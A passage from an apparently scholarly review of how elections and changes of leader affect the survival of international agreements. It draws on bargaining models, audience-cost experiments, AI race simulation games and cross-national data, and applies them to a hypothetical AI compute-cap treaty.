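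The friendly government accepts less in return for a cap as the vote approaches. One year before the vote, it accepts 2.6 in compensation for a cap that costs it 4, because signing improves its chance of re-election and gives it a better starting point for later talks.

After the election, a friendly government has a 20 per cent chance of ending the cap and a hostile one has a 40 per cent chance, regardless of the payment. A foreign power that pays the incumbent more can therefore make the cap last longer only by changing who wins. A more moderate hostile party does not always help, because it is more likely to keep the project if it wins but also more likely to win. The *Supplemental Appendix* gives an example in which the second effect is initially larger.

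### Why an incumbent may want a weak treaty

Buisseret and Bernhardt's incumbent cannot choose how hard the agreement will be to abandon, but the negotiators in *The Political Economy of Weak Treaties* (Battaglini and Harstad, 2016) can. The home country's pollution harms a foreign country, and the two negotiate a treaty with a penalty $s$ if the home country fails to cut its pollution. Compliance costs a "green" party $c_g$, the median voter $c_m$ and a "brown" party $c_b$, with $c_g<c_m<c_b$. After an election, the winner complies if the penalty exceeds its cost.

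A penalty above $c_b$ makes a strong treaty, which both parties would keep. A penalty below $c_g$ has no effect on either. Anything in between makes a weak treaty, which only the green party would keep. Under a strong treaty, voters have no reason to care which party wins, as far as the treaty goes. Under a weak one they do, and the green party's chance of winning is

$$p+\phi\,(s-c_m),$$

where $p$ is its chance when both parties would act alike and $\phi$ measures how strongly voters respond. A green incumbent therefore wants the highest penalty that the brown party would still rather pay than comply. Voters then see that electing the brown party would be expensive. A brown incumbent wants the lowest penalty that would still make the green party comply, so that voters prefer the party that will break the treaty.

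If office is valuable enough, both kinds of incumbent sign a weak treaty, even when a strong treaty or no treaty would be better for the two countries together. When they can also negotiate the size of the commitment, they promise larger cuts than they would without an election, partly because they expect that a brown winner would not fully deliver them.

The compute cap can be modeled in the same way. The cap again costs the friendly party 4 and the hostile party 8. It costs the median voter 6, and the penalty for breaking it is a loss of chip access. A penalty of 9 would keep the cap in force whichever party won. A friendly incumbent instead chooses a penalty of 8, and the hostile party, which is assumed to break the cap when indifferent, would then give up the chips. Voters would lose 8 under the hostile party and 6 under the friendly one. A hostile incumbent chooses a penalty of 4, at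 which voters would rather lose the chips than accept the cap.

Suppose the weak treaty raises a friendly incumbent's chance of re-election from 50 to 60 per cent, and withholding chips leaves the foreign power no better or worse off. The incumbent and the foreign power then prefer the weak treaty only if office is worth more than 56. If office is worth 5, as before, the treaty would have to raise the chance of re-election to about 87 per cent. The result is therefore strongest for leaders who care far more about winning than about the agreement, or when the agreement is the main issue in the election. An incumbent would have little reason to weaken a cap that few voters had heard of.

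### Technology instead of penalties

Environmental treaties often contain no explicit penalties. Battaglini and Harstad explain this by adding to their model a technology, such as renewable energy, that lowers everyone's cost of compliance. An incumbent can use this technology instead of a penalty to create a situation in which one political party would comply and the other would not. A treaty can therefore be weak in their sense even if breaking it carries no penalty.

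Technology has an advantage in a weak treaty because the brown party breaks the treaty if it wins, and the foreign country then imposes the penalty. A trade restriction hurts both countries, so the negotiators may rely on technology even when it costs more than it saves. A brown incumbent has more reason to do this, since its treaty is designed to be broken if the incumbent stays in office. If the penalty instead benefits the foreign country, as a fine would, the negotiators may invest too little in technology.

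For a compute cap, the equivalent might be public money for research on getting more out of each chip. That would make the cap easier to accept, but it could also let developers build dangerous systems without exceeding the cap. Solar panels do not make it easier to pollute in this way. Subsidies for narrow uses of AI that need little computing power would probably be safer.

### The evidence on weak treaties

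The working paper draws its cases mainly from the 1997 Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases. American negotiators had planned to promise to keep emissions no higher than in 1990, until Vice President Al Gore took charge and pushed them to accept a 7 per cent cut. Gore was preparing to run for president, and the Clinton administration hoped that the 2000 elections would make ratification easier. George W. Bush won and dropped the plan to ratify. In New Zealand, a conservative government negotiated the agreement and its Labour successor ratified it.

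These cases fit the theory but do not rule out other explanations. The US Senate had unanimously passed a resolution against such an agreement, so a Gore victory alone would probably not have been enough.

Battaglini and Harstad also present statistics, which they call preliminary, on 151 countries and 31 environmental treaties opened between 1976 and 2001. They find that democracies were more likely to sign within the first five years. This is consistent with the prediction that leaders facing elections sign more treaties, though democracies might also sign more because their citizens care more about the environment.

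The second test measures whether the treaties worked, using data on carbon dioxide emissions in 143 countries between 1960 and 2011 and seven treaties on air pollution. When each country is compared only with itself over time, each additional treaty is associated with emissions about 16 per cent lower in non-democracies but only about 5 per cent lower in democracies, as the theory predicts. Without these country-specific controls, the difference reverses. Controlling for lasting differences between countries is reasonable, but a result that changes sign when the controls change is weak support for the theory. The journal version, Battaglini and Harstad (2020), extends the theory from environmental agreements to treaties in general.

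### Leaders who cannot run again

Both bargaining models depend on incumbents who want to stay in office. *Electoral Incentives, Term Limits, and the Sustainability of Peace* (Conconi, Sahuguet and Zanardi, 2017) examines leaders whom the law prevents from staying. It uses a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which leaders choose between peace and attack. Leaders get a benefit $Z$ from holding office and bear only part of the cost of war, and voters are more likely to re-elect those who keep the peace.

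If voters always keep peaceful leaders and always remove aggressive ones, peace lasts when the discount factor is at least

$$\frac{T-R}{T-P+Z},$$

where $T$, $R$ and $P$ are, as before, a leader's payoffs from attacking alone, mutual peace and mutual conflict. With $T=12$, $R=3$, $P=1$ and $Z=10$, the threshold is 0.43. For a leader in a final term, $Z$ drops out and the threshold rises to 0.82, the same as for an autocrat whom nobody can remove. As in McGillivray and Smith's model, one leader whom voters cannot punish is enough to bring back the higher threshold.

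The model was built to explain a pattern that Conconi, Sahuguet and Zanardi (2014), in *Democratic peace and electoral accountability*, found in data on 177 countries from 1816 to 2001. An earlier version of the theory paper by Conconi and colleagues gives the predicted chance of a military dispute between two countries in a given year:

| Pair of countries | Chance of a dispute |
|---|---|
| Two autocracies | 0.57% |
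| An autocracy and a democracy | 0.63% |
| Two democracies without term limits | 0.16% |
| Two democracies, at least one leader in a first of two terms | 0.24% |
| Two democracies, at least one leader in a final term | 0.53% |

The difference between first and final terms is especially useful because it can appear within the same pair of countries. But military disputes are public and expensive, and voters may react less to a broken promise about AI training.

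Term limits do not always hurt cooperation. Conconi and colleagues mention earlier work by two of them, in which leaders with staggered terms help each other win re-election instead of making good agreements, and term limits can prevent this. The bargaining models give a similar result. In the compute-cap illustration, a hostile president who did not care about holding office again, or about the party holding it, would sign until about four weeks before the election, instead of stopping almost two years before. Such a president would also have no electoral reason to prefer a weak treaty to a strong one. It may therefore be easier to reach an agreement with a leader in a final term, though harder to make that leader keep it.

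### Does an AI agreement fit these models?

The foreign government in Buisseret and Bernhardt's model can pay any amount and stops paying when the project stops. Money fits this description but chips do not, because a successor who leaves the agreement keeps the chips already delivered and can use them for the training runs that the cap prohibited. Buisseret and Bernhardt also assume that the first deal does not change the technology available to later governments, and a shipment of chips would violate that assumption. Remote access to computing power fits the model better, because the supplier can end it when the cap ends.

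Some of what is at stake may have no price. A government that believes a lead in AI will decide its country's security might refuse any payment, and both sides benefit from avoiding a catastrophe whether or not they have paid for it. In the model's terms, the home government could then lose more from the cap than the foreign government gains, so there would be no deal to make, except perhaps just before an election.

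The second assumption is that everyone can see whether the home government complies, which is doubtful for training runs. If the foreign power might miss a violation, a government weighs the penalty multiplied by the chance of being caught. In the illustration, a penalty of 9 makes a strong treaty when detection is certain. With an 80 per cent chance of detection, the expected penalty falls to 7.2, so the hostile party breaks the cap and the treaty becomes weak, though no one intended it to be. At 40 per cent, the expected penalty is 3.6 and both parties break the cap. Better verification could prevent this, but the foreign power must also be willing to act on what it finds. Battaglini and Harstad assume that it always is, although a chip exporter might hesitate to give up the sales.

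Hidden violations also weaken the electoral part of both models. Voters cannot choose between parties based on compliance if they cannot tell whether a government is keeping the cap, and a successor can collect the payments while secretly training larger models.

Finally, both models include only one election, in one country. The foreign government's aims stay the same throughout, which poorly describes the United States as a supplier of chips. Buisseret and Bernhardt say that modeling elections on both sides is the most pressing next step for this research. In an agreement between two democracies, the home government would have to consider whether the next foreign government would keep paying, and it might demand more of the payment before either country votes.

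## Survey experiments and simulation games: who pays for a broken promise

The bargaining and repeated-game models start from assumptions about how voters treat a leader who breaks a promise. Political scientists have tried to observe this directly, mostly with survey experiments, in which they give randomly chosen groups different versions of the same story and compare the reactions. In the usual story, a president breaks their own promise, which leaves open how voters would react if a successor broke it.

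### Fearon's argument, premise by premise

Fearon modelled an international crisis as a war of attrition, in which two leaders decide at each moment whether to attack, back down or escalate. A leader who backs down incurs an audience cost, which grows as the public confrontation goes on. A bluffing leader therefore wants to back down early, and one who doesn't back down reveals a willingness to fight.

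Tomz (2009), in *The Foundations of Domestic Audience Costs*, reduces the idea to three moves. Leader A demands something worth 1 from Leader B and threatens war. B gives way or resists. If B resists, A either fights, for a payoff of $w_A$, or backs down, for a payoff of $d$, which stands for the reaction at home. A fights only if

$$w_A>d.$$

Suppose the war is worth −0.3 to A. If voters don't mind A backing down, $d$ is 0, so A would back down and B can safely resist. If voters mind enough that $d$ is 0.5, A would fight, so B gives way unless B would also rather fight than give up the prize.

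A promise of restraint works in much the same way. If breaking it would gain the leader $g$ and cost $a$ in lost support, the leader keeps it as long as $a\ge g$. A rival can rely on this only if five things are true:

1. Citizens find out about the promise and the breach.
2. They object to the breach itself, and not just to the policy.
3. They can make the leader pay.
4. The leader expects them to.
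5. The rival knows all this.

Potter and Baum (2010), in *Democratic Peace, Domestic Audience Costs, and Political Communication*, point out that the first premise requires a free press, since the public has no other reliable way to learn how a leader's foreign policy turned out. Slantchev (2006), in *Politicians, the Media, and Domestic Audience Costs*, criticises most studies for assuming audience costs without explaining how they arise. In his own model, citizens learn about a policy from the media, which can be biased, and from politicians, who have reasons to mislead them. After a change of government, the party that made the promise is often in opposition and has a strong motive to publicise the breach, which gives voters good reason to discount what it says.

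Fearon's argument also needs the leader who is tempted to break the promise to be the one who made it. A successor might pay the whole audience cost, because voters think of the promise as the country's, or none of it, because they think of it as the last president's. Let $\varphi$ be the share of $a$ that the successor pays, $g'$ the successor's own gain from dropping the promise, and $m$ the support that the successor would lose by keeping a promise after campaigning against it. The promise survives if

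$$\varphi a\ge g'+m.$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that $a$ is 16 points of approval, $g'$ is 5 and $m$ is 6. The successor would then keep the promise only if $\varphi$ were at least 0.69. The experiments below provide a good deal of evidence about $a$, but none of them measures $\varphi$.

### What leaders lose by breaking their own word

In 2004, Tomz told 1,127 American adults about a crisis in which one country sent its army to take over a neighbour. Some read that the US president stayed out, and others that the president threatened to use force and then did nothing. The invader won in both versions. Thirty-three per cent disapproved when the president stayed out, and 49 per cent disapproved when the president made the empty threat. Tomz uses this 16-point difference, plus or minus about six points, to measure the audience cost.

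Tomz (2007), *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations*, reports that audience costs appear under many conditions and rise with the level of escalation. Trager and Vavreck (2011), in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining*, find that the cost rose when the president backed down after fighting had begun, but they see no evidence that displays of force beforehand raised it. If so, a leader has little control over how politically damaging it will be to break a promise. By analogy, an AI pledge that a president announces at a summit signing ceremony may be no more binding than the same pledge in a press release.

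Leaders do seem to expect voters to punish empty threats. Tomz and three students put nearly the same story to 47 British members of Parliament in 2006. Of those who read about the empty threat, 59 per cent thought most voters would disapprove, against 15 per cent of those who read that the prime minister stayed out. With so small a sample, the true gap could be anywhere from 19 to 66 points. The MPs may also have been too pessimistic, though an exaggerated fear of voters would restrain a leader as much as an accurate one. Slightly less than half of Tomz's American respondents disapproved, but British voters might have reacted differently.

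The MPs were less sure that this gives democracies an advantage. When Tomz's team asked which kind of leader was more likely to lose power after backing down, 46 per cent said a democratic one, 32 per cent said a dictator and 22 per cent saw no difference. Some MPs observed that a dictator has nobody to share the blame with and relies on looking strong. Others added that dictators who lose power often die, while democratic leaders can retire. Weeks (2008) similarly argues in *Autocratic Audience Costs* that scholars underestimate how far domestic groups can hold non-democratic leaders to account. On this view, a Chinese leader's promise about AI could also carry audience costs, and no American-style election would replace that leader with someone who never made the promise.

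### Promises to hold back

The president in Tomz's scenario broke a promise to act, whereas a government that agrees to pause AI development promises not to act. In *Backing Out or Backing In?*, Levy, McKoy and colleagues (2015) tested both kinds of promise. They recruited 2,226 people through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, and divided them among six versions of the invasion story.

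| What the president said and did | Approval |
|---|---|
| Promised to stay out and stayed out | 51% |
| Threatened force, then stayed out | 29% |
| Threatened force, then stayed out, citing new information | 65% |
| Threatened force and used it | 53% |
| Promised to stay out, then used force | 41% |
| Promised to stay out, then used force, citing new information | 51% |

A president who broke a threat lost 22 points compared with one who stayed out all along. A president who broke a promise to stay out lost only 12 points compared with one who had threatened force and used it. When the president cited new information, the 12-point loss shrank to 2 points, which is too small to distinguish from zero. A president who dropped a threat for the same reason gained 14 points.

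This is a problem for promises of AI restraint, because a president who wants to leave a pause will nearly always have new information to cite, such as an intelligence report about a rival's data centres, and voters usually cannot check it. A successor can cite new information even more easily, because new presidents see much secret material for the first time when they take office. In the experiment, military experts agreed with the president's claim, but in a follow-up Levy and colleagues found that new intelligence alone also reduced the political penalty.

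They suspect that some respondents took "would stay out" to mean "for now" and so did not see a later use of force as a clear breach. Negotiators could make that reading less likely by giving a pause an end date and stating exactly what would count as a breach.

### When voters dislike the promise

In *Promises or Policies?*, Chaudoin (2012) objects that voters might dislike the president in Tomz's story for threatening a war as well as for breaking a promise. Doves may resent the threat, and hawks may resent the failure to fight, even if neither group cares about consistency. The results of *Trade Rage*, an experiment on tariffs, fit this objection. Americans rated a president lower for threatening to raise tariffs, but they generally supported backing down.

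Chaudoin wanted to separate the two reactions. In May and June 2012, he told about 3,500 people, also recruited through Mechanical Turk, that a European company was undercutting an American maker of metal brackets and that the president had restricted imports. Everyone read that the restrictions would save jobs. Some also read that the restrictions violated free trade agreements with Europe and that Europe would sue at the World Trade Organization. Approval was 68.8 per cent among people who read no objection to the restrictions and 58.0 per cent among those who read about the agreements.

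He then divided the respondents by their general opinion of trade.

| Opinion | Approval with no objection | Approval when told of the broken agreements | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government should encourage trade | 57.6% | 52.4% | 5.2 points |
| Neither | 73.5% | 59.5% | 14.0 points |
| Government should discourage trade | 95.2% | 88.9% | 6.3 points |

Chaudoin concludes that inconsistency matters mainly to people without firm views on the policy, but the table is weaker evidence for this than it looks. The 14-point drop is about 8 or 9 points larger than either of the other two, and the significance levels he reports imply a standard error of about 9 points for that difference, so chance could easily explain it.

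His follow-up survey is more convincing because he randomly chose whose opinions to manipulate. He first asked half the respondents loaded questions that linked trade to unemployment. News of the broken agreements then cut approval by only 2.4 points in this half, compared with 9.9 in the other.

Some of the drop in approval attributed to breaking an agreement may come from hearing any objection at all. A vague statement that the restrictions would have "adverse consequences" cut approval by 7.6 points among people with no opinion on trade, although that drop could be chance. In another survey by Chaudoin, of about 500 people, objections citing a broken promise, foreign retaliation or an adverse court ruling each reduced approval by 10 to 12 points, though the effect of the broken promise was the least certain. An AI agreement would have no equivalent of the World Trade Organization's court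 unless governments built one, but a rival could still retaliate. Losing access to foreign chips, for example, may matter even to voters who don't care whether their country keeps its word.

Chaudoin also gives a real example of the effect of policy views. Kenya joined the International Criminal Court in 2005, and the court later began proceedings against six politicians over the violence that followed the 2007 election. In a January 2012 poll, 82 per cent of people in the Nyanza region were happy about the proceedings, but only 44 per cent in the Central region were. Chaudoin attributes the gap to how popular the accused were in each region, not to different views about whether Kenya should honour a treaty.

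Most voters probably have no settled opinion on how much computing power a training run should use. If Chaudoin is right, these voters are the most likely to mind when a government breaks a promise on the issue, but they are also unlikely to hear that the promise was broken. A fight between the parties would draw their attention to it, but would also give many of them a reason to take a side.

### Promises made by a predecessor

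None of these experiments has a new leader break a predecessor's promise, so none tests $\varphi$ directly. Chaudoin's trade experiment comes closest, because he never told respondents which president had signed the agreements with Europe, and approval still fell by almost 11 points. Voters may therefore hold a president to the country's promises, whoever signed them. But respondents may not have thought about who signed, and the president in the experiment never used a successor's most natural excuse, that the last government made a bad deal.

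Evers, Fisher and Schaaf (2019) ran the experiment in *Is There a Trump Effect?* during the 2016 presidential transition. They identified the leader who backed down from a threat as Donald Trump, Barack Obama or just "The President". Republicans and Democrats punished Trump equally, and respondents punished leaders in the same non-partisan way whichever name they read. Both Trump and Obama could reduce the punishment by saying that backing down was in America's interest, and even Democrats who doubted Trump's credibility accepted this justification from him.

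Voters did not simply forgive a leader from their own party, which is mildly encouraging. But each leader in the experiment went back on their own threat rather than a predecessor's.

How much of the punishment for a broken promise a successor inherits probably depends on why voters punish leaders for it. According to Levy and colleagues, 72 per cent of respondents in Tomz's original study based their disapproval on the president "saying one thing and doing another". That complaint doesn't apply to a successor who opposed the promise from the start. Duck of Minerva's *Why Audiences (Mostly) Don't Care about Reputation in Foreign Policy* (2019) describes an experiment in which people cared more about a leader's competence than about the nation's reputation. Dropping someone else's promise isn't a sign of incompetence, and may look like correcting a mistake. Both results suggest $\varphi$ is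 low.

Answers to Levy and colleagues' follow-up questions about the president's competence, America's reputation and whether other countries would believe future American promises suggest the opposite. Worry about future promises explained the most of the punishment, while competence had a smaller and less consistent effect. A successor who breaks a promise can damage the credibility of American promises as badly as the president who made it, so voters who care about that credibility would have reason to punish either.

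Foreign governments also have to decide whether to judge a country's record or its leader's. Renshon, Dafoe and Huth (2018), in *Leader Influence and Reputation Formation in World Politics*, found in two survey experiments that countries have large reputations and leaders have somewhat smaller ones of their own. A leader's record counted for more when the leader had more influence over the decision. By that logic, a rival would treat an AI promise made by executive order mostly as evidence about the president who signed it, and a promise that needed the legislature as evidence about the country. Lupton (2018), in *Signaling Resolve*, also treats leaders as having their own reputations and stresses their early encounters with other states.

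These studies mostly concern resolve, the willingness to stand firm in a confrontation. A state can be known for its resolve and still have a poor reputation for keeping promises made by earlier leaders. If foreign governments do judge leaders mainly by their countries' records, that is also a problem for leader-specific punishment, which requires them to start afresh with each new leader.

The missing experiment would be easy to design but would need a large sample. Researchers would tell respondents that a president kept or broke an AI agreement, and that either this president or the previous one had signed it. $\varphi$ would be the drop in approval for breaking the predecessor's agreement divided by the drop for breaking the president's own. If the true drops were 16 and 8 points, researchers would need about 4,700 respondents for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference, roughly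 four times as many as Tomz had. They would need still more to test whether a campaign pledge to leave the agreement excuses the successor.

### Audience costs in real crises

Snyder and Borghard, in a 2011 article, complain that supporters of audience cost theory have shown very little evidence of these costs in real crises, as opposed to simulated ones. They found hardly any themselves. Leaders mostly avoid threats that would limit their options, and Snyder and Borghard found no case in which a dovish public punished a leader for failing to carry out a threat. Citizens did care about national honour, but largely regardless of whether their leader had made an explicit threat. Authoritarian governments that received threats did not see audience costs the way the theory requires. According to the Wikipedia article *Audience cost*, the historian Marc Trachtenberg examined a dozen great-power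 crises and found no evidence of audience costs.

Tomz gives the standard reply that leaders avoid making threats they might have to break if they know that voters will punish them for it. Historians then find few leaders who suffered an audience cost, even if fear of one shaped every decision. This is a good answer to the absence of punished leaders, and it is the main reason for using experiments.

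The reply does not answer the point about foreign governments. American voters' willingness to punish a president for abandoning an AI agreement makes the agreement more credible to officials in Beijing only if those officials believe voters would do it. The reply also implies that leaders who fear audience costs can protect themselves by promising very little, which may be one reason governments like AI declarations that commit nobody to anything specific.

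The reply is weaker for inherited promises. An incumbent can avoid audience costs by never making a risky promise, but a successor inherits promises, including some they would never have made. Changes of government should therefore let researchers observe some of the broken promises, and some of the punishment, that leaders' caution usually prevents. The cases are still not random, because incumbents can choose promises that their rivals will find hard to drop, and voters may have elected the successor to drop the promise.

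### The Intelligence Rising games

Researchers can also study a successor's behaviour by having people play the role in a simulation game. In Intelligence Rising, a tabletop role-playing game, teams represent the United States, China and AI companies as they compete to build what the designers call radically transformative AI. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* draws on 43 games that Shahar Avin, James Fox and Ross Gruetzemacher ran between September 2020 and July 2024, totalling almost 200 hours of play.

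Each turn represents two years, and a dice roll decides the American presidential election every second turn, matching the real four-year cycle. The odds depend on factors such as the economy, unrest over unemployment and foreign interference. If the presidency changes hands, the American team has to act as the new president.

The three facilitators concluded that elections disrupt American strategy. Before a vote, the American team sometimes used its actions only to help the president or their party win. Under the game's first tabletop rules, each team had only two policy actions a turn, so a team that spent the whole turn before an election on campaigning gave up half of its presidential term. After a change of party, the new president often broke with the previous strategy. The facilitators found changes from a Democrat to a Republican "usually very disruptive to trust and agreements",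 and thought such games tended to end badly for the world. They judged the Chinese team more predictable and usually more responsible about catastrophic risks.

These are the recollections of three people who designed the game, ran it and wrote the paper, as they acknowledge. A colleague who had not run any games led them through a structured exercise. Each listed recurring patterns separately, and then they grouped the answers together. They had written records for only 17 of the 43 games, plus reports to clients for about a quarter. They had also shared lessons for years, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent observers would be. The paper does not report how many games included a change of party, or how many agreements collapsed after one.

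The players were an unusual group too. At least 39 games included people who worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so, and the five conference games all took place at meetings of the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI risk is common. Only seven games took place in the United States, against 21 in Britain. The facilitators noticed that even American players were bad at switching quickly from playing a president of one party to playing one from the other. They also say the amount of disruption depended on how players chose to portray the new president. The disruption they observed may therefore partly reflect how people who worry about AI, many of them in Britain, imagine a Republican president would behave.

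The same caution applies to the Chinese team. Most players came from Europe and North America, and many were less comfortable playing Chinese leaders than Western ones. The rules required the American team to face regular elections, while the paper describes no comparable event for China, such as a succession struggle. A team that keeps the same leader throughout will look more consistent. The games show what might follow if elections interrupted American policy every four years and nothing interrupted Chinese policy, but not that the two countries behave this way.

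Agreements in the games also failed when elections played no part. Only a few games produced a deal to slow AI development or pursue it jointly. In some games, the facilitator then secretly asked each party whether it would comply, and usually at least one team with substantial AI research cheated. Governments sometimes acted firmly on safety early in a game, then lost interest. In almost every game, the facilitator explicitly offered the team about to deploy the most advanced AI the option of waiting because of safety concerns, and no team took it. An agreement might well have broken down even if the president had stayed in office for the whole game.

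Because the dice partly decide who wins each election, a better study could compare agreements that went through a change of party with agreements that did not, much as in a survey experiment. Facilitators would have to write down the odds before each roll, since the state of the game affects them, and record afterwards whether the agreement survived. The main obstacle would be the small sample. If 30 per cent of agreements collapsed without a change of party and 60 per cent with one, researchers would need about 42 agreements of each kind for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference, and most of the 43 games never produced an agreement.

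In 2023, the designers added a "policy tree" to the game, based on newer research into AI regulation, and they left games that used it out of the analysis. A British charity, Technology Strategy Roleplay, took the game over in 2024 and has been adding facilitators, which would make the judgments less dependent on three people. Facilitators could learn more about changes of government by also varying the rules, for example by giving China an uncertain succession or letting an American president serve throughout.

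## Cross-national data: how alliances, trade and conflict fare when leaders change

The Intelligence Rising games produced too few agreements to show how a new president affects them. There are far more historical cases, because new leaders regularly inherit alliances, trade relations and wars, and political scientists have spent the past two decades measuring what happens next. None of these cases involved AI, but the new leaders, unlike survey respondents, had real commitments to keep or break.

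### Counting coalitions instead of leaders

Some of these studies count every new leader, while others count only coalition changes, using the dataset that Mattes, Leeds and Matsumura published in 2016. Under the coding rules described in *Arming the new Sheriff in Town* (Mehrl 2025), a coalition change occurs in a democracy when the successor belongs to a different party, and in an autocracy when power passes from one ruling clique or regime to another. A prince who inherits the throne therefore does not count, and neither does a general who replaces another member of the same junta. About half of all leader changes are coalition changes.

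Mixing the two kinds of turnover can hide an effect. Suppose a coalition change makes a country 10 percentage points more likely to leave an alliance, while any other change of leader makes no difference. If half of all leader changes are coalition changes, a researcher who counts them all together will find an average effect of 5 points, and in a small sample may not detect any effect.

The party rule is still crude. In 2021 the Social Democrat Olaf Scholz replaced the Christian Democrat Angela Merkel as German chancellor, which looks like a coalition change if one considers only the leader's party. Mattes (2023) says in *Book Talk*, an interview about her research, that her theory predicted little change in German foreign policy because the Social Democrats had already been part of Merkel's government. The rule can also miss real changes, since two leaders of the same party may disagree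 about a war.

### Alliances, UN votes, sanctions and trade

Leeds and colleagues tested the pessimistic view of elections on alliances between pairs of countries from 1919 to 1989. According to the literature review in *Political Leadership Changes and the Withdrawal from Military Coalition Operations, 1946–2001* (Pilster, Böhmelt and Tago, 2015), they found that a coalition change in a non-democracy raised the risk that it would break an alliance. They found no such effect in democracies, either for coalition changes or for new leaders in general. The same review cites an earlier study by Gartzke and Gleditsch, who concluded that regular turnover does make democracies less reliable allies. The two results may conflict less than they seem to, because a country can remain in an alliance and still fail to help when war comes.

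Leeds and Mattes (2022), in *Domestic Interests, Democracy, and Foreign Policy Change*, extended the work to alliances, votes in the UN General Assembly, economic sanctions and trade. Their data cover every country with more than 500,000 people between 1919 and 2018. In all four areas, foreign policy was more likely to shift after a coalition change, though Mattes says this pattern appears for sanctions only when the United States, which keeps its sanctions unusually steady, is excluded. Democracies changed less than non-democracies in alliances, UN votes and sanctions. In trade, both were more likely to change course after a coalition change.

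UN votes are a useful check because nearly every country votes in the General Assembly, while alliances and sanctions mostly involve powerful states. Mattes, Leeds and Carroll studied these votes in 2015, and Mehrl cites their work among several studies in which new leaders change foreign policy most when they bring a new coalition to power and when their country is not a democracy.

McGillivray and Smith, testing their theory of leader-specific punishment, found that trade between two countries stays about the same when a democracy changes its leader but falls when an autocracy does. Leeds and Mattes later found that trade also shifts in democracies if the new leader has different supporters. Both results could be right. If about half of new democratic leaders have the same supporters as their predecessors, a study that groups all new leaders together could miss a shift that occurs only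 in the other half.

Mattes gives two reasons why democracies are more stable. One is that democratic leaders need the support of many people, so successive leaders are likely to share some supporters. An American president needs the support of roughly half the voters, while the rulers of an oligarchy may need only 5 per cent of the population. If each new leader's supporters were drawn at random, half of a new president's supporters would also have backed the last president, but only 5 per cent of a new oligarch's would have backed the last oligarch.

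The other reason is that legislatures, courts and officials obstruct leaders. Donald Trump constantly criticised NATO in his first term, but Congress voted overwhelmingly to support it and the United States stayed in. South Africa's government tried to leave the International Criminal Court until a court ruled that it needed parliament's approval. In the Philippines, Rodrigo Duterte announced a move away from the United States and towards China, but officials used to working with the Americans helped to stop it.

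These studies measure the effect of each coalition change, but a foreign government also needs to know how often such changes happen. A democracy could be less likely than an autocracy to drop a commitment after each change and still be the less reliable partner, because its coalitions change more often. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a democracy changes coalition every eight years on average and drops a given commitment 10 per cent of the time when it does, while an autocracy changes coalition every 40 years and drops the commitment 30 per cent of the time. Each year, the democracy then has a 1.25 per cent chance of dropping the commitment this way, and the autocracy has a 0.75 per cent chance.

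### Troops who went home early

José Luis Rodríguez Zapatero won Spain's election in March 2004 after promising to bring the country's 1,300 soldiers home from Iraq, and did so within two months. To find out how typical this was, Pilster and colleagues collected 43 military operations between 1946 and 2001 in which two or more countries fought together with over 1,000 troops in total. They excluded the country leading each operation, leaving 143 contributions by 62 countries. The contributing country changed its leader while its troops were abroad in 33 of these cases and defected from the coalition in 19, nearly always by withdrawing early.

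A change of leader raised the chance of defection by about 10 percentage points on average, a large effect given that only 13 per cent of contributions ended in defection. Pilster and colleagues then matched each of the 33 contributions in which the leader changed with a similar one in which the leader stayed. This gave estimates of 11 to 28 points.

Their fullest model also takes account of regime type and elections. It gives these chances of defection for an otherwise typical contribution:

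| Contributing country | Same leader | New leader |
|---|---|---|
| Democracy, no election during the mission | 0.8% | 1.6% |
| Democracy, election during the mission | 2.5% | 5.1% |
| Non-democracy, no election | 5.9% | 13.1% |
| Non-democracy, election | 2.8% | 6.2% |

A new leader roughly doubles the risk of defection in every row. Even so, a democracy with both an election and a new leader was slightly less likely to defect than a non-democracy with neither. It is uncertain whether the doubling is really so regular. The same model's coefficients imply that a new leader multiplies the odds of defection by about 6.4 in non-democracies but only 1.6 in democracies, and with 19 defections even that difference could easily be due to chance.

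In democracies, elections tripled the risk whether or not the leader changed. Before the Australian election of March 1993, for example, Paul Keating's Labor government insisted on an early withdrawal from Somalia so that the opposition could not attack it over the mission. Incumbents can therefore break a promise before any turnover, because they adjust to what voters or the opposition want.

The study has two larger weaknesses. It counts new leaders rather than coalition changes, because only two democracies in the data changed coalition and then withdrew (Ireland from Cyprus after 1973, and Italy from Lebanon after 1983). It also leaves out how each war was going. A failing war can cause both a change of government and a withdrawal, even if the new leader has no particular wish to leave.

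Pilster and colleagues also compare two countries that fought alongside the United States in Vietnam. South Korea kept the same ruler, Park Chung-hee, and stayed until American operations ended in 1973. Australia had four prime ministers, all from the Liberal Party, and the third, John Gorton, announced a gradual withdrawal in December 1969. Gorton doubted both Australia's allies and the strategy of fighting communism far from home. A coalition count misses this kind of change. But South Korea earned far more money from the war, and the United States had begun to withdraw its own troops before Gorton's announcement, so the change of leader may not explain much of the difference.

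Pilster and colleagues suggest that one reason for such withdrawals is that supporters and allies may forgive leaders for ending a commitment in which those leaders never invested their own political capital. This would imply a low $\varphi$, the share of the audience cost that a successor bears for breaking an inherited promise. But the withdrawals are equally consistent with new leaders bearing the full cost and deciding that leaving is worth it.

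### Arms orders that continue

Mehrl expected new leaders to disrupt the arms trade too, because a supplier can't be sure what a new leader will do with the weapons. The study covers orders for major conventional weapons from 1950 to 2022 between pairs of countries where the buyer had ordered from the seller in the previous five years. Its main models compare each pair with itself over time.

New leaders made no statistically significant difference to the chance of an order the following year. Coalition changes had a significant effect in only one of the four main versions, where they lowered the chance by 1.5 percentage points. Even at the far end of the margin of error, the drop is less than 3 points, so the result rules out a large effect, which a failure to find one does not always do. The few other significant effects were in countries that were not autocracies, or not highly personalised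 autocracies, the reverse of what Mehrl expected.

Mehrl measures only whether a country placed at least one order, so a new government that halved its orders would look the same as one that cut nothing. Mehrl's explanation is that suppliers may work to keep the relationship going. After Myanmar's generals seized power in February 2021, China and Russia kept supplying them, while Israel, the Netherlands and South Korea no longer appeared among the reported suppliers. On this explanation, a seller continues because it wants influence over the new leaders, whether or not it trusts them. A country that supplies AI chips might similarly keep selling to a new government to hold it to an agreement.

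### The turnover trap

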